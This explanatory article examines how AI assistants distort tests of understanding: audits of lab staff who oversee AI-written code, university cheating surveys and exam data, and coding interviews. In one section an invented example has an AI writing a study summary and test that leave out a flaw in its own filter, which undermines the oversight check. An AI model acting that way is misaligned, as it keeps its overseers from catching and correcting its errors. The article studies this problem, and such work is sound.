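# When AI assistants help staff pass tests of their own understanding

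## What does a test of staff understanding measure, and how can an AI assistant spoil it?

A *comprehension check* is any quiz, interview or exercise meant to show whether a person understands a given piece of work or subject. Examples include a university exam and a programming problem that a software company sets for a job applicant. Such checks assume that the person who gives the answers also worked them out. This assumption used to need little justification, but AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have weakened it because they can answer questions and write text and computer code on request.

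The companies that build these assistants face an unusual version of the problem, because AI now produces much of the work that their staff are supposed to understand. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Citing the company's stock-market filing, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that the share had passed 90% by September 2026, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has put the share there at 80%, a figure that Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April,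 up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved the result, as EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer thought the figure relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

These percentages describe who wrote the code but do not show whether anybody reads it. Some staff have said that they mostly do not read it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He added, in a line that Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, as saying that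 staff now have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy has produced, whereas people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

A remark from an Anthropic employee is often quoted alongside these. On days when everything breaks, the employee said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In Anthropic's original, the remark is part of a reflection on how the work feels on good and bad days, and it does not mention reading code. The employee describes losing track of their own project, which is arguably closer to what a comprehension check is for. Another employee quoted in the same piece had written no code for about five months.

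A few quotations cannot show how common this is. Bodkin and colleagues looked for broader evidence in open-source projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and comment on one another's proposed changes. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, people consistently reviewed roughly 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. But by mid-2026 they left only 46% as many comments per thousand lines of reviewed code as in early 2024 on those changes, and 36% as many on changes that AI had visibly helped to write. This evidence is indirect, because a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, and the leading companies' internal code may fare better or worse. Still, it suggests that the trouble starts with volume, since AI can write more code than experts have time to read long before it writes code too difficult for them to follow.

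The companies say that people remain in charge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes staff who still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Anthropic describes engineers who direct and review, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with Claude's output. These accounts may be true, but a person can direct and approve work without understanding it. A company or a regulator might therefore want proof that somebody understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors obtain this proof by questioning the responsible staff. The person being tested would then be an *overseer*, someone responsible for checking, approving or correcting an AI system's work. The system that could help them pass might be the *overseen AI*, the one whose work they are supposed to check.

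### What a score stands for

An examiner can't observe understanding directly and has to infer it from answers. *Validity* is the degree to which the result supports that inference. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives the example of a first-year calculus question. A student who evaluated the integral correctly, with correct working, had shown the examiner something worth knowing, but "the mark was never about the integral"; it was about the competence behind the working. Examiners used the working as a stand-in because it was easy to mark at scale, whereas judgment and reasoning take much more effort to draw out and grade.

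Osano lays out the reasoning as a chain:

what the examiner cares about → the task → the performance → the conclusion about the person

Each arrow can fail, and some failed long before AI. Osano cites the old finding that students learn to state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it to decide whether a function has one. This gap can exist even when a question looks like a test of concepts, so asking "harder" questions does not automatically close it. With AI, the performance may come from both the student's competence and the machine's assistance, and the examiner sees only the combined result.

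A test can measure two things. *Unaided understanding* is what a person can explain, predict or diagnose without an AI assistant. *Assisted performance* is what a person and an assistant achieve together. Ansari (2026) makes the same distinction for university assessment in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*. A secure task, taken under controlled conditions, shows unaided ability, while an open task shows the quality of work done with the tools available, and a grade from one is poor evidence for the other. One can even rise while the other falls. Ansari cites a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students, in which unguided access to AI greatly improved practice scores but lowered scores in an unaided exam in the same session.

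Employers have a decent case for testing staff with the assistant available. If engineers always have it at work, a test without it measures a situation that rarely arises. AI help with checking is also valuable. When Anthropic ran an automated Claude reviewer over past changes to its code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People often add that calculators did not ruin mathematics, and Osano agrees but doubts that AI systems are comparable. A calculator is reliable within a narrow range and useless outside it, so people still had to learn everything above arithmetic, whereas an AI system produces plausible output across the whole range and gives no sign when it is wrong. Somebody has to be able to recognize its errors, so Osano's rule is that students may safely delegate only as much as they can independently verify.

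The rule also applies fairly strongly to overseers. An engineer who builds a feature with an assistant can point to the feature, but an engineer whose job is to notice when the assistant has gone wrong has little to offer if all of their knowledge comes from that assistant. The company therefore needs to measure what the overseer understands without help, even if they will use tools in their daily work.

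Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. If a release depends on an engineer passing a comprehension check, then the engineer, the manager and the company all want the pass, and there are ways to get it without learning the material.

### Answering, coaching and writing the test

An invented case helps separate the ways an assistant can interfere. An AI system has written a filter that removes low-quality documents from the text a company uses to train its next model. The filter also silently discards any document whose language it cannot identify. An engineer approved the filter and now has to answer questions about it.

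The crudest way an assistant can help is by answering questions during the test. The engineer has the assistant open in another window, pastes in the question about unidentified languages and reads back its correct reply. The reply doesn't show whether the engineer understands the filter, because they would have given the same one either way.

Coaching doesn't affect that step, but it damages a later one. Suppose the engineer rehearses twenty likely questions with the assistant the evening before, then takes the test without help. The answers are now the engineer's own. But the examiner is using ten questions to judge how the engineer would answer hundreds of others, and after rehearsal the ten answers no longer support that judgment. The engineer can recite what happens to a document in an unidentified language and may still not know what happens to one that is half Welsh and half English.

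A good tutor produces understanding, and a pass that follows from real learning is a correct result, so coaching is not always a fault. But the pass may still not support the conclusion the company wants. If the company wants to show that the engineer understood the filter when approving it last month, learning it last night does not help. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat cramming as a separate problem from AI-supplied answers. Coaching can also mislead. Osano observes that a step-by-step explanation helps people learn when it is correct but makes an error persuasive when it is not, so a coached engineer may come away confident in a wrong answer.

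An assistant can spoil a test earlier still, by writing the study material or the test itself. Suppose it writes a two-page summary of the filter that leaves out the discarded documents, and the examiner draws the questions from that summary. The engineer studies honestly, sits the test in a supervised room and gets full marks. The engineer understands the summary, but the examiner can't infer that they understand the filter, because the summary omits what is most likely to cause trouble. Supervision would not reveal the problem, since nobody has cheated. If the same AI system wrote both the filter and the summary, a mistake in one can carry over into the other.

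Supervision can address the most obvious problem, an assistant answering for staff, but it does very little about coaching or a badly designed test. A company that strictly supervises its exams may therefore still get results that don't show how well staff understand the material.

### A worked example: 100 engineers

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of an AI assistant answering the test questions. Of 100 engineers, 50 understand the system they are responsible for and 50 do not. Without AI, an engineer who understands the system passes 90% of the time, and one who doesn't understand it passes 20% of the time through luck or general knowledge. Anyone who uses an AI assistant during the test passes 95% of the time, whether or not they understand the system.

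If nobody uses AI, 45 of the 50 engineers who understand pass (90%), and so do 10 of the 50 who do not (20%). So 45 of the 55 passes, or 82%, come from engineers who understand.

Now suppose a quarter of the engineers use AI, spread evenly over both groups, so that each group has 12.5 users on average. The expected number of passes rises from 45 to 45.6 among engineers who understand and from 10 to 19.4 among those who do not. The expected total rises to 65, with 70% of passes coming from engineers who understand. If everyone uses AI, both groups pass at the same rate.

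| Engineers using AI | Expected passes | Passes by those who understand | Passes by those who do not | Share of passes from those who understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| A quarter | 65 | 45.6 | 19.4 | 70% |
| All | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |

In the last row, a pass carries no information about whether an engineer understands, because half of those who passed understand, the same share as among all the engineers before the test. The pass rate rose from 55% in the first row to 95% in the last, although the same share of engineers understood in both.

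A pass is informative only because people who understand pass more often than people who do not. Without AI, the ratio of their pass rates is 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1. It falls to about 2.4 to 1 when a quarter of the engineers use AI, and to 1 to 1 when all of them do.

The even spread is a generous assumption, since engineers who know they would fail have more reason to seek help. If all 25 AI users come from the group that does not understand, about 74 engineers pass and only 61% of them understand. If everyone in that group uses AI and nobody else does, a pass becomes very slight evidence *against* understanding, because that group passes 95% of the time and the engineers who understand pass 90% of the time.

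A pass is also weaker evidence of understanding when few engineers understand the system than when half do. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 engineers understand it, the sort of situation a worried company would be testing for. Even if nobody uses AI, 9 of those 10 pass, along with 18 of the other 90, so two-thirds of the passes go to engineers who don't understand the system.

A manager who sees only the pass rate cannot tell these cases apart. Suppose the company runs a training course, and the number of its 100 engineers who pass rises from 55 to 90. That is the expected result if all 100 now understand the system and nobody used AI, but also if the course taught nobody anything and seven in eight engineers had an assistant open during the test.

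## How far has AI use distorted university assessment results?

Universities have already faced the manager's problem of telling real learning from AI help. Researchers have asked students whether they cheat, compared marks before and after an exam moved into a supervised room, and measured how much assessment is still unsupervised.

Surveys of cheating measure rule-breaking, so they only partly show how far AI has distorted results. If a lecturer allows AI and a student hands in an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote, nobody has cheated, but the mark is poor evidence of what the student understands. Asking an assistant to fix the spelling is cheating if the rules forbid it, though it hardly changes what the mark shows about the student's understanding.

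### What students admit

In the largest survey so far, published in *Science* in May 2026, Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues questioned more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in the United States. Greenwood's *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (2026) reports that 37% of the students used generative AI at least monthly and 9% said they used it to cheat. Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the university, describes the 9% as a share of the students who used AI, roughly two-thirds of the sample. If so, about 6% of all the students admitted cheating.

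*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a figure ten times as large, with 94% of students having used generative AI to help with assessed work. The report, written for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, is based on a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates.

The HEPI survey listed ways of using AI and asked students which they had ever tried when preparing assessed work. The 94% includes every student who ticked at least one item, so comparing it with the other numbers does not show that nearly everyone now cheats. The survey also asked which uses students considered acceptable.

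| Use of AI when preparing assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising a relevant article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring the student's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text that the student edits before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI-generated text directly | 12% | 15% |

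Most universities would not treat what the first few rows describe as cheating. Of the 55 policy documents Ansari examined, only 4 prohibited AI by default, while 24 permitted it within limits and 14 left the decision to teaching staff. The sample leans heavily towards the UK and includes about ten policies for academic authors, so the proportions are only a rough guide. Some courses now encourage or require students to use AI.

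The last row comes closest to what people usually mean by cheating with AI. The share of students who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in the 2024 survey to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. The share who considered this acceptable also rose, from 3% in 2024 to 15% in 2026. Some students who hand in unedited AI text would presumably tell a researcher, sincerely, that they had not cheated.

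For *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (2025), Newton asked UK undergraduates in August 2024 whether they had used AI tools to cheat in the previous 12 months. About 8.9% said yes, and another 9.4% said they had used the tools but did not know whether it was cheating. One student had used AI to turn research notes into a first draft and called this cheating, while another had asked ChatGPT for an essay plan and did not consider it cheating. Yet 85% of those surveyed agreed that they knew their university's rules.

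Students may also be reluctant to confess, even anonymously. Newton therefore used a *list experiment*, which estimates how many people in a group have done something without revealing which ones. One group of about 600 students saw six harmless statements, such as one about wearing glasses, and reported only how many were true of them. A similar group saw the same six plus a statement that they had used AI to cheat. If the first group averaged 2.50 true statements and the second averaged 2.72, the extra 0.22 would imply that 22% of the second group had cheated.

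Newton's estimate by this method was 21.9%, more than double the direct answer. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 35%. The low end barely differs from what students admitted openly. However, Newton cites an earlier study in Vietnam that found a similar gap, with 9.6% admitting cheating directly and 23.7% indirectly, which makes it more likely that students are reluctant to admit cheating when asked directly.

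Chirikov's team also questioned students indirectly, so reluctance to admit misuse does not easily explain why its figure of 9% was so much lower than Newton's for almost the same period. The countries and samples differed, and chance could explain much of the gap. Chirikov regards 9% as conservative because it misses students who did not recognise that their use of AI broke the rules.

The survey data is also old. Chirikov's team collected it in spring 2024, and he told Kapoor that the survey already feels like something "from a past life". In the HEPI surveys, the share of students using AI for assessed work rose from just over half in 2024 to 89% in 2025, and then to 94%. More frequent use may bring more cheating. In the *Science* study, 26% of daily users reported cheating, compared with 7% of monthly users. Chirikov cautions that students who are inclined to cheat may use AI more often,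 so frequent use may not be the cause.

In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, the philosopher Victor Kumar (2026) reports a much higher figure from an informal poll of his introductory class, in which 68% admitted using AI in violation of course policies. The poll covered only one class and asked about breaking policies, which can include minor infractions that students might not call cheating. Cheating with AI is very probably more common than it was in spring 2024, but the difference between 9% and 68% doesn't measure the increase.

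### A take-home exam at Brown

Marks provide evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on students admitting to it. The best-known case comes from Brown University, where the economist Roberto Serrano taught an advanced course on welfare economics and social choice in spring 2026. He normally held exams in person. The previous December, a gunman on campus had killed two people and wounded nine, including two of Serrano's students. Serrano let his 86 students take the closed-book midterm at home so that nobody had to sit in a classroom.

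Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that students averaged 96 on Serrano's exam and 40 of them scored 100. Earlier classes had averaged between 65 and 80 on exams that Serrano considered easier. When his graders gave ChatGPT the questions, it proved one result with a convoluted argument, although a short, direct proof existed. Dozens of students had given the same argument.

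Serrano told the class that the final would be in person, and that only the final would count if its results did not roughly match the midterm's. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine missed the final, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, which relays figures from the news site Inside Higher Ed. The remaining 59 averaged 48.6, the lowest average for a final in the course's history, and 19 failed.

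*An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that 22 of the 27 students who left or stayed away had perfect midterm scores. That is 81%, compared with 31% (18 of 59) of those who sat the final. Students who had honestly earned 100 should have had the least to fear from another exam, so the difference suggests that some of the perfect scores were not honestly earned. Still, some students may have left for other reasons, including the distress about classrooms that had led Serrano to offer a take-home exam.

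The comparison probably was not distorted much by the number of students who left, although it means the two averages describe different groups. Inside Higher Ed plotted both scores for each of the 59 students who remained. Nearly all had scored between 85 and 100 on the midterm, and most scored much lower on the final. Three fell from 100 to zero, but leaving them out raises the final average only to about 51.

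The midterm results are hard to explain without widespread outside help. The exam was harder than usual, and the class is unlikely to have been unusually able. Enrolment had roughly tripled, and Serrano wonders whether students came because the syllabus promised take-home exams. If so, the class should, if anything, have been weaker than usual.

Some of the help may have come from classmates. Students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" exams and lost points on the same questions, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). One student could have asked ChatGPT for the convoluted proof and passed it to several friends. The shared proof is good evidence that AI supplied answers to the class, but not of how many students used AI themselves.

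The average of 48.6 on the final is much harder to interpret. The larger class may have included many students poorly suited to an advanced mathematical course. Some had probably planned for a take-home final and studied too little, and some must have found three hours in an exam room on that campus frightening. A final also usually covers more material than a midterm.

The fall of 47 points is therefore a poor measure of how much AI added. Compared with the averages of 65 to 80 in earlier years, the midterm average was about 16 to 31 points too high, or more allowing for the harder paper. The rest of the fall occurred because this class did worse than earlier ones. AI may have contributed to that too, if students did not learn the material because they expected its help, but the marks are not enough to separate this effect from those of enrolment and stress.

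The marks also cannot show which students cheated. The highest scorer on the final, for example, got 95 on both exams. Brown's administrators told Serrano to report each case individually, which he called ridiculous given the evidence about the class as a whole. He had a strong case that the midterm no longer measured understanding, and he voided it. But a disciplinary panel has to judge each student separately, and a suspicious class average is not enough evidence against any one of them.

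Two of Serrano's colleagues have noticed a similar pattern without changing their exam format. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson told The Brown Daily Herald that he now sees perfect homework alongside poor test results. Sylvia Kuo said that her exam scores had fallen over the previous year, although the content had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. These observations are informal, but they are harder to explain by the shooting and a tripled enrolment.

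### A supervised exam in Norway

A Norwegian business school provides a comparison with more students and no suspicion of cheating. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers five years of grades for 1,066 students in a compulsory course on organisational theory and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any resources, including AI tools. In 2025, they sat a closed-book exam in a supervised room without internet access.

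The failure rate stayed between about 3% and 6% in the take-home years, then rose to 18.4% in 2025. Fewer students got a B or C and slightly more got an E, while the proportion with an A hardly changed. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance (χ² = 60.62 with 5 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), and the change in failures accounted for about 81% of the χ² statistic.

The course content, grading criteria and lead examiner stayed the same, so changes in them could not have skewed the comparison. The questions changed each year, but the examiners designed them to be similar in structure and difficulty. They also discussed the risk of marking the 2025 students down for rougher prose, since people write less elegantly in an exam room than at home.

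The researchers think AI had been helping weaker students pass, but the timing gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the students of 2021 and 2022 had little or no access to such tools, yet their failure rates were already low. Failures then rose modestly up to 2023 and fell in 2024. If AI had rescued large numbers of students, failures should have dropped more clearly once it became available.

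The researchers' explanation could still be right if students were learning less because they relied on AI, while AI also made up for what they had not learned. The failure rate would then have stayed level until the exam was supervised. The researchers suggest that some students had become dependent on AI. But the course had no supervised exam before ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether 18% of the 2021 students would also have failed a closed-book paper.

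The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The new format removed textbooks and notes along with AI, set a stricter time limit and put students under the pressure of an exam hall. All of these changes are likely to hurt borderline students most, so either the loss of AI or the other changes could explain why the top grades stayed stable. One experiment also complicates the idea that AI mainly helps the weakest students. *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes a graduate course in time series analysis in which two cohorts each had AI for one of two midterms. Access was associated with higher scores only when students were adequately prepared.

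Neither Brown nor UiT recorded who used AI, and neither had the same students take equivalent exams with AI as the only difference. Whatever caused the UiT results, they do support the more modest conclusion that a pass on the open take-home exam and a pass on the supervised exam are not equal evidence of unaided understanding, even though a transcript shows both as the same grade in the same course.

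### Half a million grades

Isolating the effect of AI requires grades from before ChatGPT and some courses that AI could hardly affect. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, had both in a set of more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, covering every autumn from 2018 to 2025. Texas law requires public universities to publish their syllabuses, so he could use those from autumn 2022, published three months before ChatGPT, to see how much writing and coding each course required.

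His method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much grades changed in courses with a lot of writing and coding and in courses with little. This removes the general drift towards higher grades that had been going on for decades. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in the courses more exposed to AI, to about 30% above its 2022 level.

Chirikov found that grades in these courses rose significantly more where homework counted for more of the final grade. If the rise came from students learning more with AI's help, or from stronger students moving into the courses, it should have appeared whether homework or supervised exams counted more, because better-prepared students should do better in both. He also repeated the analysis with oral presentations, where AI is less useful, and found no effect on grades.

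This is much stronger evidence than either single course provides. It also agrees with work by Hausman and colleagues (2025), which Chirikov cites. They followed students at an Israeli university across courses with take-home and in-class assessment, and found that grades in the take-home courses rose and bunched together once AI was available.

The Texas data come from one university, describe whole courses instead of individual students, and do not record who used AI. Many of the students may have had permission to use it, since the university let teachers set their own rules, so much of the 13-point rise in grades could have happened without anyone cheating. The data also don't measure how many of the students with new A grades lacked the skills that the course was supposed to teach.

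### How much assessment is still unsupervised

If AI inflates marks mainly in unsupervised assessments, the overall distortion depends on how much universities use them. In August 2026, the British think tank Policy Exchange published a report by Newton that called for an immediate end to unsupervised remote exams. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026), the report found that 78% of universities used online remote exams for marks that count, only 10% supervised all of them online, and 70% planned to continue.

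The data behind these figures are two years older than the report. They match the results that Newton and Draper (2025), in *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations*, obtained by sending freedom-of-information requests to UK universities in June 2024. The requests concerned the academic year 2023/24. The percentages also have different bases, which matters for how far one can generalise from them:

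- Of 119 universities, 93 used online remote exams in some form (78%).
- Of 89 universities that used such exams and gave details, 9 applied *proctoring*, here meaning supervision by software or a locked-down browser, to all of them (10%), while 61 applied it to none.
- Of 67 universities that answered a question about the following year, 47 had no plans to reduce the number of unsupervised exams (70%). Another 13 planned a reduction, and none planned an increase.

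A university counts towards the 78% whether it ran three such exams or more than a thousand. Newton and Draper did not define "examination" in their requests, and they included timed online tests that some universities do not call exams. Still, 68 universities reported a total of 16,744 unsupervised online exams. Many of their policies required students to work alone or without outside sources, although the universities did not try to check. About a third of the policies did not mention generative AI.

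Students' own estimates give a better idea of how much of a degree depends on unsupervised work. In Newton's survey, 91% had written essays or similar coursework in the previous year, and 55% had taken unsupervised online exams. On average across all the students, coursework made up about 52% of their assessment and unsupervised exams about 28%. These figures rely on memory, and the two categories may overlap, but they suggest that well over half of a typical UK student's marks came from unsupervised work.

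This means that AI could have distorted over half of the marks, not that it did. The opportunity has become more tempting as the tools have improved. Newton and Draper note that the first versions of ChatGPT averaged 54% on a range of published multiple-choice exams, while GPT-4 averaged 75%. A later version scored 94% on the UK's medical licensing assessment. All of these models are now well out of date. Markers also seldom notice AI-written answers, as Scarfe and colleagues found in a blind test that Newton and Draper cite.

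Universities have begun to supervise assessments more. In the HEPI poll of December 2025, 65% of students said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. Serrano has permanently given up take-home exams and no longer counts homework towards grades. Princeton's faculty voted in May 2026 to put a proctor in every exam room, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams. Several degree programmes at Aarhus University in Denmark are replacing take-home assignments with on-site and oral exams, according to Omnibus' *Artificial intelligence forces several degree programmes at Aarhus University to change exams*.

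The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* accepts that unprotected remote exams and take-home essays are vulnerable, but opposes a general return to older methods. Chirikov worries that a short supervised exam can test only a narrow set of skills and misses those that students develop by struggling with a problem for weeks.

The 2023/24 figures predate most of these changes, so the share of UK universities that rely on unsupervised online exams may now be well below 78%. Graduates assessed under the earlier arrangements are already applying for jobs, and the Policy Exchange report suggests that employers are having to set their own additional tests.

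## What has AI done to coding interviews?

In a coding interview, an employer gives a job applicant programming problems and uses the answers to predict how well the applicant would do the job. As in a check on whether an engineer understands a particular program, the answers have to be the applicant's own. For the prediction to be accurate, the skill being tested also has to matter in the job, and AI has made both conditions less likely to hold.

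Most large employers use several stages. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, lists the main ones, apart from interviews about past behaviour, as follows:

| Stage | What the applicant does | What employers hope to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Timed online test | Solves short puzzles that software marks | Whether the applicant can program at all |
| Take-home task | Builds or improves a program over several hours | How the applicant handles a larger, more realistic problem |
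| Live coding | Solves a problem while talking to an interviewer, often by video | How the applicant reasons and communicates |
| Design interview | Sketches a large system and defends the choices | Whether the applicant can weigh trade-offs |

An assistant can now do most of the work in the online test and the take-home task. According to Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, a coding tool could solve most of the technical tasks in the company's two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. The software company GitLab asks applicants to review code and fix its faults. GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group*, a planning document from April 2026, estimates that assistants can find 90–99% of common code issues and can also write the explanations and fixes.

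In live coding and design interviews, applicants still have to speak, but an AI assistant can tell them what to say. There is little evidence about this in design interviews, but there is an experiment on live coding.

### Applicants who secretly used ChatGPT

The experiment is small and, by the standards of AI, old. interviewing.io, a company that sells practice interviews, had run it by February 2024, when Business Today's *ChatGPT is so good that tech interviewers can't tell* (2024) reported the results. According to Mroczka's *How hard is it to cheat in technical interviews with ChatGPT?*, the company recruited engineers with at least four years' experience who believed they could cheat without getting caught, and told them to rely on ChatGPT instead of their own skill. The interviewers thought they were taking part in a study of how consistent their decisions were.

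Each interviewer asked one of three kinds of question. Some copied a problem word for word from LeetCode, a website of practice problems. Others altered a LeetCode problem, for example by asking applicants to sort four values instead of three. The rest wrote a new problem, such as finding the user with the median level of engagement in a chat log. The company ran 37 interviews and discarded five in which the applicant had not meaningfully used ChatGPT.

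| Type of question | Usable interviews | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from LeetCode | 11 | 73% |
| Altered | 9 | 67% |
| New | 12 | 25% |
| Ordinary practice interviews on the site | – | 53% |

The numbers give weaker support than they seem to for Mroczka's conclusion that employers should switch to new questions immediately. The 73% pass rate on copied questions represents eight of 11 people. If 53% normally pass, eight or more out of 11 would pass about 16% of the time by chance, so the apparent advantage could easily be luck. The low pass rate on new questions is also hard to interpret, because no honest applicants answered them. ChatGPT may have been bad at them, or they may have been harder than the LeetCode-style problems behind the 53%.

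Across all three groups, 17 of the 32 applicants passed, which is also 53%. Applicants told not to use their own skill therefore did about as well as the site's ordinary users, who presumably used theirs.

More strikingly, none of the interviewers mentioned cheating, though they had several chances to raise concerns afterwards. When an applicant stumbled over an answer from ChatGPT, interviewers attributed this to lack of practice. Even so, zero detections in 32 interviews is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The interviews had sound but no video, and nobody had warned the interviewers to look for AI, so detection may be better with a camera on and a suspicious interviewer.

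The advice to write new questions works less well than it used to. In 2023, Tristan Hume of Anthropic designed a live interview question that depended more on problem-solving than on knowledge, because early Claude models already knew the common tasks. Hume wrote in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) that Claude 3 Opus solved the first part of the question and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still used the question because its other live questions were no more resistant to AI.

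### What interviewers report

By 2025, interviewers had become much more suspicious. *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025) reported a survey of 63 people who interview for interviewing.io and also work at technology companies, 45 of them at large ones such as Google and Meta. Among those at large companies, 81% had suspected an applicant of cheating with AI and 31% had caught one.

These percentages count interviewers, not applicants. An interviewer who has suspected one applicant out of 200 is included in the 81%. The same caution applies to a British survey by the Institute of Student Employers, in which 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct during recruitment. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) explains that this figure covers other misconduct as well as unauthorised AI use.

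Company policies on AI use in interviews were still emerging when *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 hiring professionals in ten countries. The respondents were split on whether they preferred applicants who show skill with AI. The sample is small and came partly through the researchers' own contacts, so it may not represent employers in general.

In Orosz's survey, 58% of interviewers at the largest companies had changed their questions to make AI less useful. Some ask what would happen if a particular line of code were missing. Some ask questions too quickly for an applicant to type them into an assistant, and others ask the same question twice, expecting a chatbot to answer differently the second time. Repeating a question seems a weak test, since honest applicants may also rephrase their answers, and those using a chatbot can scroll up to its first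 answer.

Many interviewers have also made their questions harder, which can backfire. If the assistant can solve a harder question but some capable applicants can't, more honest applicants fail while those with hidden help pass as easily as before. The interviewer then learns less from a pass than they would with the easier question.

### Figures from companies that sell detection

The alarming statistic that 38.5% of applicants use AI to cheat in interviews comes from Fabric, a company whose software conducts job interviews and looks for signs of cheating. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the software ran 19,368 interviews and flagged 7,457 applicants. On Fabric's website, *How Employers Are Trying to Fight Cheating During Interviews* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) presents these flags as "Actually detected cheating."

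A flag shows only that an applicant's behaviour matched a pattern in the software. Estimating the cheating rate from flags requires the *false positive rate*, which is the share of honest applicants whom the software wrongly flags, and the share of cheats it misses. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants cheat. If the software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the 900 honest applicants, it flags 39% of all applicants. If 500 cheat and the software catches 385 of them and flags no honest applicants, it flags 38.5%.

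Fabric also reports that 61% of flagged applicants scored high enough to pass, and treats them as cheats who would otherwise have got through. Some may have cheated, but capable applicants flagged by mistake would also pass. SocialTalent's *Fabric’s Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells* adds that Fabric does not explain why its software flagged 48% of applicants for technical roles and only 12% for sales. Programmers may cheat more, or the software may treat long silences as suspicious when applicants are thinking about code.

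The testing company CodeSignal has published a similar figure. It flagged 35% of its supervised assessments in 2025, up from 16% in 2024, according to BriefGlance's *AI Hiring's Integrity Crisis* (2026). Those flags include plagiarism and people taking tests for somebody else. The increase could reflect more cheating, more sensitive software or a different mix of customers. Both companies sell a remedy for the problem they measure, and neither figure can be used to estimate how many applicants cheat.

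### In-person interviews and AI-assisted interviews

Employers disagree about what to do partly because a coding interview can fail in two ways. Applicants may secretly get help, so their answers are weak evidence of their own ability, or they may answer honestly using a skill the job no longer requires. Interviewing applicants in person deals with secret help, while letting them use AI is mainly a response to the change in the job.

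Google is trying both. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company wanted to make sure "the fundamentals are there", and Orosz expected it to hold more interviews in person. In an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, 62.5% of those in the information sector required applicants to take skills tests, and around 70% had moved these tests to proctored or in-person sessions, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026).

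Applicants may not mind in-person interviews. The research firm Gartner (2025) found that 62% said they were more likely to apply for a job if the employer required them. But flights, hotels and meeting rooms cost money, so Orosz expects even these employers to keep their early screening remote. An honest applicant can then lose out to people with hidden help before reaching the in-person stage.

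Google's other approach is a pilot that lets some applicants for junior and mid-level jobs in the United States use an AI assistant. In *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, Shibu (2026) reported from an internal document that interviewers assess "AI fluency", which includes how applicants prompt the assistant and debug the results. The assistant is Google's Gemini, according to Exponent's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026).

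Several companies had already done something similar:

- Shopify lets applicants use any tool they like. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that those who do without usually lose to those who use one. He asks applicants whether the generated code is any good, and has seen engineers prompt over and over for a fix that needed one changed character. He wants them to use AI "90-95%" of the time.
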